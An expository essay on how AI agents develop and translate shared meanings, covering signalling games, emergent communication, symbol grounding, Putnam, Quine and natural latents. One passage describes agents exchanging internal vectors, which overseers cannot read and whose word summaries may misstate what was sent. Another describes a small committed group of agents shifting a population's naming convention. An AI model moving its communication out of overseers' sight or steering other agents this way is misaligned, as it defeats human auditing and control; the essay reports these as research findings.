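If a sender from one system meets a receiver from the other, every act is wrong, and the pair would do better to ignore the signals. Skyrms points out that the signals still carry the maximum possible information, since each one identifies the state and determines the act exactly. The two hospitals that numbered their grades in opposite directions were in the same position. Agents that see their scores would quickly notice a complete reversal, but a partial mismatch, such as the one over "high-risk", produces fewer failures.

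A signal's meaning also depends on what the agents gain from using it. Skyrms considers a game with three states but only two signals and two acts. At a bank, the states could be routine, concerning and severe cases, and the acts could be freezing an account and leaving it open. Suppose that in a concerning case, freezing scores e and leaving the account open scores 1 − e. If e is 0.8, the agents do best to use one signal for both concerning and severe cases. If e is 0.2, they do best to group concerning cases with routine ones. Two banks with different payoffs could therefore each develop an optimal code from the same files, but their signals for "freeze" would cover different cases.

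### How a convention forms

The agents can find a convention without understanding the game. In one of Skyrms's models, the sender has an urn for each state, with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls that stand for acts. Each agent chooses by drawing a ball from the relevant urn, and after a success it puts the ball back with another of the same kind. If an urn starts with one ball of each of two kinds, a single success raises the chance of repeating that choice from 1/2 to 2/3. In the two-state game with equally likely states, Skyrms reports a proof that such learners reach a signalling system with probability one. The system they reach depends on luck in the early draws.

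According to *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, learners in games with more than two states can settle on a poorer code in which some states share a signal. For example, with three signals and three acts, a sender might use signal 1 for both routine and concerning cases, and use signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for severe ones. The receiver treats signal 1 as routine and the other two as severe. If the states are equally common, the pair is right two thirds of the time, but neither agent can improve the code alone. If the sender reserved signal 3 for concerning cases, the receiver would still treat them as severe. If only the receiver changed, taking signal 3 to mean concerning, it would be wrong whenever it received that signal, because the sender uses it only for severe cases.

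In the simulations, such codes were more likely when some states were more common than others, and less likely when agents also learned from failures. Most real cases at a bank are routine, so the first finding is relevant there.

### Talking Heads

In Lewis's game, the agents start with a list of states. A robot with a camera has no such list and must decide for itself which differences to notice. The roboticist Luc Steels and his collaborators built the Talking Heads experiment in the late 1990s to see whether agents could develop categories and words together. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes public runs in Antwerp in 1999 and in Cambridge and London in 2000, during which people could also teach the agents words over the internet.

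The agents took turns controlling cameras that faced a whiteboard covered with coloured shapes. Steels and Kaplan (1999), in *Situated Grounded Word Semantics*, describe each round of their "guessing game":

1. The speaker picks an object and finds a category that separates it from the others, such as low redness or a position near the left edge.
2. It sends a word for that category, inventing one if necessary.
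3. The hearer applies its own meaning for the word and points to the object it thinks the speaker has picked.
4. If the hearer is wrong, the speaker points to the right object, and both agents adjust their words and categories.

In one experiment, 20 agents were succeeding in almost every game after about 1,000 games, or about 100 per agent. "Va" became the dominant word for one of the objects. But after 3,000 games, agents still used it with three different meanings: a range of redness, a range of blueness and a range of heights on the board. All three picked out the same object, so no game had failed because of the difference.

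The experimenters then moved the object close to another one, so that height no longer distinguished the two. Success dropped but soon recovered, and the meaning based on height disappeared. Both colour meanings survived because the move had not affected them. The agents could not detect this remaining difference in meaning. Steels and Kaplan note that agents cannot inspect each other's internal states and that the game rewards them only for finding the right object.

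The Talking Heads experiment tied invented words to perception. It also showed that agents can agree on what a word refers to in every situation they have met and still disagree in new ones. False correspondences survived in Euzenat's experiments for a similar reason.

### Codes that neural networks learn

From about 2016, researchers repeated such games with neural networks, which can learn from raw images and develop a code by trial and error. They call this emergent communication. Some early codes looked impressive at first, but less so after researchers examined how the agents used them.

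In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) trained one agent to answer another's questions about an object's shape, colour and style. With 64 possible objects and a large enough vocabulary, the answering agent learned a separate code for each object, which made the questions pointless. The pair solved the task, but their code had no word for "red" that they could reuse for a new red object. Codes with reusable parts appeared when the researchers reduced the vocabulary and stopped the answering agent from remembering earlier turns.

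*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) examined two agents that identified photographs for each other. The agents' internal representations of the images became very similar but did not capture what kinds of objects the images showed. The agents could even succeed at this task with images of random noise. They had probably learned to tell pictures apart by lower-level visual patterns, though an observer who saw them succeed with pictures of dogs and cats might have concluded that one symbol meant "dog".

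These studies used small networks that have little in common with today's language models. They still show that a reward for completing a task does not by itself favour human concepts over others that work.

### Translating an invented code

An observer who wants to translate such a code first needs a standard for a correct translation. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed that two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs. The best translation of a signal z is the human message w that minimises

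E[D(β(z) ‖ β(w))]

Here β(z) is the listener's probability for each state of the world after it receives z, and β(w) is the same for w. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. E averages over the situations in which agents might use the messages.

Suppose 700 of the bank's 1,000 cases are routine, 260 are concerning and 40 are severe, and a policy agent with an invented code sends "zib" for every case that isn't routine. A listener who receives "zib" should then believe there is an 87 per cent chance that the case is concerning and a 13 per cent chance that it is severe. The table compares three possible English translations of "zib", using invented figures for the beliefs that the second translation would produce.

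| Candidate | Routine | Concerning | Severe | Divergence from "zib" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is a case" | 70% | 26% | 4% | 1.20 |
| "This needs a closer look" | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.02 |
| "This is severe" | 0% | 0% | 100% | Infinite |

The second candidate is easily the best match. The third candidate's divergence is infinite because it excludes concerning cases, which make up most of what "zib" covers. A translator that looked only for messages people and agents send in the same situations might choose the first, since people could say it about any case.

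The criterion depends only on a message's effect, so it works even if the agents' code has no grammar or words in the human sense. But it can't distinguish meanings that produce the same beliefs in every situation tested. Before the experimenters moved the object, all three meanings of "va" would have had the same translation.

The 2017 method also needed examples of agents and people communicating in the same games. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to do without these paired examples. In their game, a sender described a photograph with six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and a receiver had to find the photograph among ten. They then trained a translation system on the agents' messages and on English captions, without indicating which caption belonged with which message. The system learned partly by translating messages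 into English and back.

The researchers varied how closely the nine wrong photographs resembled the right one. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human-written reference.

| Wrong photographs | Receiver's accuracy | Translation's BLEU score |
|---|---|---|
| Same category, such as other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| Same broad group, such as cows | 77.4% | 6.08 |
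| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| One from each of nine other categories | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| Any, with untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 |

The scores are far above those for untrained agents, so the messages contain something the system can translate, but a score of 9 is still very low. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, but it had far fewer of those to learn from, so the comparison does not show that the agents' code is easier to translate than Chinese.

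A translation can also score higher on BLEU by sounding like a typical caption. A better check is CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. The best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for translations of untrained agents' messages and 0.29 for real captions, so they closed less than a third of the gap between the two. The translations often named the main object but added things that were not in the image, such as a computer mouse.

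Levy and colleagues suspect that agents that had to tell one giraffe from another relied on low-level features such as camera angle and background. Most messages in the tests had already appeared in training, up to 99 per cent in the giraffe-type game, so the agents were largely reusing codes from training. The researchers did not check whether the receiver could still find the right photograph after a message had been translated into English and back. They suggest this for future work, and it would come closer to testing whether a translation preserves the listener's beliefs.

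### Meeting an unfamiliar partner

Levy and colleagues also repeated each game from different random starting points. The translation scores for the same photographs were almost uncorrelated between runs, which suggests that each pair of agents developed its own code. A pair's success is therefore weak evidence of how well either agent would communicate with a new partner.

In a Lewis game, the number of perfect conventions grows quickly with the number of states and signals. With ten of each, there are 3,628,800. A sender and a receiver that learned their conventions independently would succeed in one round out of ten on average, no better than guessing.

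Lewis's solution was salience, meaning that one option stands out to everyone. His example is a person who warns others about quicksand by leaving a scarecrow in it, sunk up to the chest. Huttegger objects that this works only if the next traveller already sees a scarecrow as standing for a person, which is the kind of shared understanding the theory was supposed to explain.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed a training method that does not rely on such an understanding, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Agents usually train with copies of themselves, so they can come to depend on an arbitrary choice that the copy shares. Other-play removes this advantage by relabelling the partner's options at random during training, wherever the relabelling leaves the game itself unchanged. The agents learn the strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

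E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the score and φ is a random relabelling of this kind.

In the simplest example, two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained with copies of themselves settle on one of the nine, but two agents trained separately this way would match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The other-play training method shuffles the nine identical levers, so agents learn to pull the tenth and score 0.9 with any partner trained the same way. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, the method also improved agents' play with separately trained partners and with people.

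Other-play helps less when a code is made of arbitrary signals. If signals 1 and 2 are interchangeable, shuffling them removes all their information, and every strategy in the two-state game averages ½. The agents need a real difference between the signals. Suppose sending signal 2 lowers the score by 0.1, sending signal 1 has no penalty, and 70 per cent of cases are routine. A code that uses signal 1 for routine cases scores 0.97, while the reverse scores 0.93. Separately trained agents that each found the best code would then choose the same one. Strangers who play several rounds and see the results can also use an early success to settle on a code.

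### Naming games among language models

Language models rarely start from arbitrary symbols. They have learned from much of the same text, so some options probably stand out to all of them, much like the salient options in Lewis's account. They can also form conventions that nobody wrote into their instructions.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether agents would settle on a shared name, using groups of 24 to 200 agents built on Llama and Claude models. In each round, two agents picked a name from the same list, usually of single letters, and gained points if they matched. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information that it belonged to a larger group. One name nevertheless spread through the whole population.

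Some names won much more often than chance would predict, even when a single agent with no history showed no preference among them. Testing one agent would therefore have missed a bias that appeared only when many interacted. A small group of agents that always used another name could also change the whole population's convention, though the size of the group needed varied widely between models. An outsider could use such a group to change how a community of agents behaves.

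The names in this game did not refer to anything. The agents scored by choosing "M" together, so the result shows that language models can coordinate on a label, but not whether they would apply it to the same cases.

### Exchanging vectors instead of words

A language model works internally with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and turns them into words only at the end. Some researchers want agents to communicate without words. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that the conversion loses information because many different internal states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't tell which state the sender was in. They expect the errors to build up over a long exchange.

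Converting a model's internal state into tokens could lose a lot of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. But much of the internal state is irrelevant to the message, and a good message leaves most of it out. Zhou and colleagues' formula adds up the errors from every step but doesn't allow for an agent that notices a misunderstanding and asks about it. Their argument is theoretical, so it can't establish how much of the lost information matters.

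Engineers have tried several ways for models to exchange information directly. In one, the sender transmits its cache, which stores the vectors it has computed for each token it has read. A model uses these vectors to produce the next token, so the receiver can continue almost as if it had read the sender's text and done the same computation itself.

Sharing meanings is easiest between copies of one model, which use the same numbers in the same way. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou and colleagues (2025) had such copies pass on their caches without extra training. They reported up to 14.6 per cent higher accuracy than the comparison methods, with at least 70 per cent fewer output tokens.

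Models from different families can have different numbers of layers and use their vectors differently, so one model can't use another's cache directly. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache for another, including across families such as Qwen and Llama. It reported accuracy roughly 3 to 5 per cent higher than when the models exchanged text, at about twice the speed or better. The tests relied heavily on multiple-choice questions and small open models, so they provide little evidence about long tasks between agents with different principals. Each direction between two models also needs its own converter, so ten different models would need 90, and an update to one model could make 18 of them out of date.

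A cache could help with some semantic gaps. If the policy agent's instructions define "high-risk" and the cache includes those instructions, the receiver gets the definition along with the request. But the receiver could have got the same definition as text, and if it was fine-tuned on a narrower threshold, it might still apply that threshold. The converter also learns from how well the receiver does on the training questions. Like the players of the guessing game, two models could do well on those questions and still differ in ways the questions don't test.

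People supervising the agents would also lose the ability to read the exchange. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of this research, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present direct exchange as more efficient because it avoids converting vectors to words and back, but acknowledge that people can't read the vectors directly, since a single number in one usually has no clear meaning of its own. A compliance officer could search a text log for the moment when "high-risk" became "severe", but couldn't do this with a log of caches without a translator. An engineer could ask each agent to summarise in words what it had sent, though the summary might omit or misstate part of what the other agent received. The audit that Schoenegger and colleagues propose would still work, because it does not depend on how the agents communicate.

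## What connects an agent's words to the world?

The Talking Heads robots could point to the object that a word stood for. A program that handles only text may use the word "horse" in thousands of sensible sentences without being able to point to a horse. Symbol grounding is whatever connects the word to actual horses. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what grounding requires and whether language models have it. The dispute matters because a listener usually assumes that a speaker who talks sensibly about high-risk cases could also recognise one.

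### A dictionary in an unknown language

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, receiving strings of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese, but he follows rules that tell him which characters to send back, based only on their shapes, and his replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs the same rules, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand it either.

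Critics reply that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand what he doesn't. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, accepts this reply but thinks Searle's argument still leaves us to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that follows the rules does not.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, treated Searle's room as one case of a wider problem and added his own case, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. An adult might make progress as codebreakers do, by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks that a learner with no first language could never begin, even with access to all of Chinese literature. Any meaning in the symbols would be "parasitic on the meanings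 in our heads".

Harnad aimed at a narrower target than Searle. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Searle objected to neural networks as well as to programs that manipulate symbols by rule, while Harnad objected only to the latter and hoped that networks could help solve the problem. His solution has three layers:

1. An iconic representation is a copy of what the senses receive, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By comparing copies, a system can judge how alike two views are.
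2. A categorical representation keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things the system might confuse them with. This lets the system name a horse when it sees one. A neural network could learn the features from examples and feedback on its answers.
3. A symbolic representation combines names that the system can already apply. Harnad's example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes".

Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could use the last definition to identify a zebra at first sight. So only some words need a direct connection to the senses, and the rest are connected through definitions. To pass Harnad's largely behavioural test, a system must be able to tell apart, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admits that a system could pass without having meanings in the subjective sense.

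### Can a designer supply the meaning?

In Harnad's scheme, somebody has to tell the network when it has named a horse correctly. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, object that this person supplies the meaning the system was supposed to develop. Under their proposed "zero semantical commitment condition", an agent may start with sensors, memory and ways of learning, but not with any meanings, and nobody may load meanings into it.

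Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition to an imaginary robot called PERC, which has a camera and Harnad's three layers. PERC is supposed to form a category such as "quadruped animal". If its network learns from labelled examples, a trainer has chosen the examples and corrected the answers. If the network groups images without labels, a designer has still built in biases towards some groupings, and a person has to check whether the groups make sense. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them break the condition. They add that such systems may still work in practice.

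Müller doubts that anything could meet the condition, including Floridi and Taddeo's own later solution. In that solution, an agent's first meanings are internal states that correspond directly to its actions, as in a simple device that follows a wall. Müller asks how this differs from a sunflower turning towards the sun. A symbol can be used rightly or wrongly only if the agent has a goal it can succeed or fail at, but the condition seems to forbid both innate goals and goals from a designer. The condition would also seem to rule out explaining how a species developed language, since evolution gives animals much of what they start with.

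Müller suggests setting aside the experience of understanding and asking how to explain and reproduce what meaning enables an agent to do. That is also the more useful question when an agent works for a principal. A bank's compliance department wants to supply the meaning of "high-risk" itself, so the agent doesn't need to develop one from scratch. The difficulty is getting the agent to apply the word as the department intends.

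### Putnam's permutation argument

In work published between 1977 and 1981, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no set of true sentences, however large, can determine what its words refer to. If he is right, a designer can't give an agent's words their meaning just by giving the agent a complete set of true sentences.

This example uses three case files and three sentences: case 417 is high-risk, case 418 is high-risk, and case 419 is not. The table shows the intended interpretation and a second one that shifts every reference to the next file.

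| Expression | Intended reference | Permuted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Case 417" | File 417 | File 418 |
| "Case 418" | File 418 | File 419 |
| "Case 419" | File 419 | File 417 |
| "High-risk" | Files 417 and 418 | Files 418 and 419 |

On the second interpretation, "case 417 is high-risk" means that file 418 is in the group containing files 418 and 419, which is true. The other two sentences also remain true, though every name refers to the wrong file. The substitutes do not have to be files. In a similar example about sprinters, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* replaces the runners with the numbers 3, 4 and 5, and "is Jamaican" with "is odd".

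The method is general. Let I be the intended interpretation, which assigns a thing to each name a and a set of things to each predicate P, and let π be any reshuffling of the things. The permuted interpretation is

I\*(a) = π(I(a))

I\*(P) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(P)}

The name "a" refers to something in the set for P under I exactly when it does under I\*, so "a is P" has the same truth value under both. The same holds for relations if π is applied to each member of every pair. With three files, there are six such interpretations, including the intended one, and with 1,000 files there are 1,000 factorial.

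An extra axiom could separate the two hospitals' grading scales because the hospitals already agreed on what "goes first" meant. Putnam reinterprets every word at once, including "goes first", so a further axiom would only be another sentence to reinterpret. His argument also applies to Guarino's richer account of meaning, in which each word has an extension in every possible situation. Putnam showed how to reinterpret "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible situation.

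### Causes and natural classes

An obvious reply is that file 417, not file 418, caused the agent's statement about "case 417". The agent typed the number, the database returned file 417, and the agent based its statement on the file's contents. On a causal theory of reference, this history rules out the permuted interpretation.

Putnam answered that a causal theory is "just more theory". If someone adds the sentence "a name refers to the file that causes its use", an interpreter can apply the permutation to "refers" and "causes" as well as every other word, and the sentence will still be true.

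Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought this answer confused two requirements. The causal theory requires the causal relation to hold between the name and the file, whatever anyone says about it. Requiring only that a sentence about causes come out true is much weaker. Lewis conceded that a defender of the causal theory can't win the debate by explaining it, because the challenger can always ask what the words of the explanation refer to. But the theory may still be correct, and its words may refer because of the very relation it describes.

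Lewis himself preferred another constraint, that the right interpretation strikes the best balance between making people's statements true and assigning their words to natural groups. Of all the ways to group things, only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. The silver things form a more natural group than the metal things, which form a more natural group than the green things. Putnam's reinterpreted "cat" does badly on naturalness because it covers cherries in some situations and cats or quarks in others.

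According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, most philosophers appear to side with Lewis and with Michael Resnik, who found a gap in Putnam's reasoning. Putnam assumes that every condition on an interpretation corresponds to something the theory can state. Resnik's counterexample is the condition that all the theory's sentences are true, since a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Whether newer versions of the argument avoid this objection is an open question. Putnam eventually rejected the argument, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

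The two constraints help to different degrees with the words that agents exchange. Causal links can tie "case 417" to a file. Natural groups may help with "gold" or "horse", but no natural boundary separates severe cases from concerning ones, so an extension of 40 files is about as natural as one of 300. If one of them is correct, it is because of a decision somebody made at the bank.

### Can words learned from text refer?

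A model trained only on text resembles Harnad's learner with the whole of Chinese literature. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates such a model with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. The octopus handles small talk well, but then the other speaker describes how to build a coconut catapult, and later asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give useful help because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "stick" refers to.

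The prediction that the octopus would fail in conversation now looks doubtful. A model that has read survival guides can give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus's failure depends partly on how little it had read. But a system with access only to text still couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however much it had read.

Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied a related question mathematically, with a learner that gets more than raw text. It can check any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as a programmer's test might assert that x + 1 equals 4. It must represent expressions so that two representations match exactly when the values do. If each expression's value stays the same in every context, the learner can succeed by going through all expressions in a fixed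 order and representing each by the first one with the same value. But when values can depend on context, for some families of languages no program can succeed, because two expressions might first differ in a context the learner hasn't tried.

This result rules out a program that succeeds in every case, but it doesn't establish that a model will fail on English. Even under the positive result, a successful learner would know which expressions have the same value, but not what that value is. Permuting what the expressions refer to, as Putnam did, would leave all the answers the learner received unchanged.

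Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that words have a history of use as well as a form. They imagine a student, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a single sentence, which wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano. The name refers to Peano even though Luke's only substantial belief about him is wrong and fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to Luke's membership of a speech community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

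A language model trained on the same sentence may be in Luke's position. Its lack of experience with Peano doesn't count against it, since Luke has none either. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle. One objection is that a speaker has to intend to use a word as the community does. They reply that a child may have this intention only implicitly, and they leave open whether a model can have even an implicit one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the objection. Luke can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, so reference could require intention even though it requires little knowledge.

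*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a less favorable view of the same history. It argues that human authors connected their words to the world through perception, action and accountability to one another for what they said, and that models get around the grounding problem without solving it by reusing the results. In its view, models can't add to the grounding of human language, and they reduce it when they hallucinate. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept much of this, since they too think a model's words are linked to Peano through other people. They differ from the paper on whether that indirect link is enough for the model's own words to refer.

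The octopus argument and the argument from history also answer different questions. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask only whether a model's words refer to anything, while Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn the relation between words and meanings. Both arguments could be right, as Putnam's example of trees illustrates. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they point at an elm and call it a beech, so their word "beech" refers to beeches. An agent that can't tell the two trees apart either could refer to beeches in a report and still cut down an elm by mistake.

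### Does adding senses help?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that extra senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient to connect a model's words to the world. In their view, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if training or evolution selected it for doing so. A model with a camera might receive plenty of information about horses but never be corrected when it gets them wrong. A text-only model might meet both conditions through fine-tuning on human preferences, if the raters reward answers for being true. That connection would depend on the raters' judgement, so the model would also learn their mistakes.

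*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) gives models questions about an invented word, "kluben", without worked examples, and treats it as a sign of grounding if a model constructs a meaning for the word. This resembles Harnad's third layer, where a system works out "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes". The test provides little evidence about the first two layers, because a written question can't establish whether the words in the answer connect to anything outside the text.

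In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked inside models to trace how information about the surroundings affects the prediction of a word, as when a horse in a scene makes "horse" more likely. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, where components called attention heads gather the relevant information from the input. It appeared in Transformers, the design behind most language models, and in newer state-space models, as well as in dialogue that included images. It did not appear in unidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input in order and carries forward a running memory.

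This is evidence that a model can learn to use its surroundings when it chooses words, without being trained specifically to do so. It would not satisfy Taddeo and Floridi, because people supplied training data that already paired scenes with words. The evidence also concerns a link within the model's input, and how well that link holds for new objects is a separate question.

### Grounded agents with different extensions

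Even Harnad's full solution would leave room for semantic gaps. A categorical representation needs only the features that separate horses from the things a particular agent might confuse them with, and these depend on what the agent has encountered. Suppose one agent learned "horse" on a farm with horses and cattle, and identifies horses by their lack of horns. Another learned it among horses and donkeys, and identifies them by the length of their ears. Both can name every horse they have seen. On a farm with 60 horses and 10 hornless, long-eared mules, the first agent reports 70 horses and the second reports 60. Both define "zebra" as "a striped horse", but only the first would call a mule with painted stripes a zebra.

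Even when words are causally linked to the world, two speakers can use the same word for different things without noticing. In another of Putnam's thought experiments, people on a distant planet have a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, speakers there and on Earth hold the same beliefs about what they call "water" and draw the same inferences from them. But their words refer to different liquids, because each group's use of the word traces back to its local liquid. Similarly, agents at two companies could each use "the backup server" in a way that is reliably connected to a real machine, and agree that the server is full and needs replacing before either noticed that they were discussing different machines.

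The argument from history also changes how one might describe the "high-risk" example. If both agents defer to the compliance department, as ordinary speakers defer to botanists about beeches, then "high-risk" in their messages refers to whatever the department counts as high-risk. The agents mean the same thing by the word but misapply it, the policy agent too broadly and the execution agent too narrowly. If meaning instead depends on where each agent applies the word, they mean different things by it. Either way, fixing the problem requires someone to compare the agents' decisions with the department's.

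Language models complicate the question of whom an agent defers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, one for each kind of text in its training data, and that this could leave the reference of its words quite indeterminate. They add that people face the same problem on a smaller scale. "High-risk" has separate histories in banking, insurance and medicine, so two agents may each have inherited the word from real experts discussing real cases, but from experts in different fields.

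## Can agents that make the same predictions have different concepts?

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that two agents can apply a word to the same cases, and predict the same things about those cases, yet mean different things by it. Schoenegger and colleagues borrowed his idea of meaning for their protocol.

### Quine's "gavagai"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's thought experiment about a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. Once she has worked out the words for yes and no, she points to another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker says yes. When she points to an owl, the speaker says no. After enough such tests, she can be confident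 that whatever prompts the speaker to accept "Gavagai" would also prompt her to accept "Lo, a rabbit".

A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a rabbit part, such as an ear, so every answer that supports the first guess supports the second equally well.

A translator could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning, since an ear is not a foot. Quine replied that asking this question requires already having a translation of "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", then "gavagai" could still mean "rabbit part". Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine by arguing that a translator can always adjust the translations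 of other words to fit.

Quine also had a general method, much like Putnam's permutation, for replacing each object with a substitute, such as all of space and time except that object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he considered this a "trivial proof" that the reference of words is indeterminate. He made a stronger claim about whole sentences, that two equally good translations could differ over what a sentence says, but he had no realistic example and later called it a conjecture. One difficulty is that a good translation must also preserve links between sentences, such as which ones make a speaker more likely to accept others, and it is unclear whether two translations that really differ in meaning could both do so.

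Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody takes this to mean that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because even after someone has chosen a complete theory of nature, which settles all the physical facts, more than one translation would still fit those facts.

Communication can still succeed despite this. Quine judged it by how smoothly a conversation goes and how well each side can predict the other's reactions, and by that standard people translate successfully all the time. As long as the difference between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" changes nothing that either agent does, it is harmless, and by Abbaschian's definition it is not a misunderstanding. If an agent asked to count rabbits counted ears and feet, the difference would show in its answers, and this would no longer be the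 kind of case Quine described.

Quine also asked a related question that matters more here, which is whether two complete theories could agree on every observation and still be different theories. They could differ trivially, if one were a German translation of the other. Quine called it an open question whether they could differ more seriously, so that no reinterpretation of one theory's terms would turn it into the other. The question has definite answers for small probabilistic models, where a mathematician can write down every variable.

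### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, which explains why the observables are related. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable he uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's can work out the value of hers.

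The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

It satisfies redundancy if each observable is enough, alone, to work out its value:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in a distant one.

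The theorem assumes that both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if, and only if, hers is a natural latent.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know the value of Bob's variable. The observables are then independent, so f₁(X₁) is independent of f₂(X₂). But these two quantities are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. Alice's variable therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

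The proof that redundancy is necessary is even shorter. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known it can't vary, so it is independent of X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover this choice, her variable must be a function of X₁. Bob may also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

The assumption that Alice's variable satisfies mediation is necessary. Without it, she could use a constant, which is a function of any variable Bob might use but is useless to both of them.

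The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction, because Bob's variable may contain details that Alice's lacks. If his is also a natural latent, each variable is a function of the other. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words go with which variables. It doesn't resolve Quine's problem either, because "a rabbit is present" and "an undetached rabbit part is present" are always true together, so the theorem treats them as the same variable.

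### One shared bit, and two bits that usually agree

Suppose two departments of a bank each keep a record of the same payment. Each record shows whether the payment cleared, and the two always match on this. Each also has a reference number that the department picks at random. Alice's latent variable is whether the payment cleared. This is a natural latent because anyone can read it off either record, and once it is known, neither record gives any further information about the other.

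Bob might use the whole first record, including its reference number, as his latent variable. Or he might use "bounced" where Alice uses "cleared". Either way, Alice's variable is a function of his.

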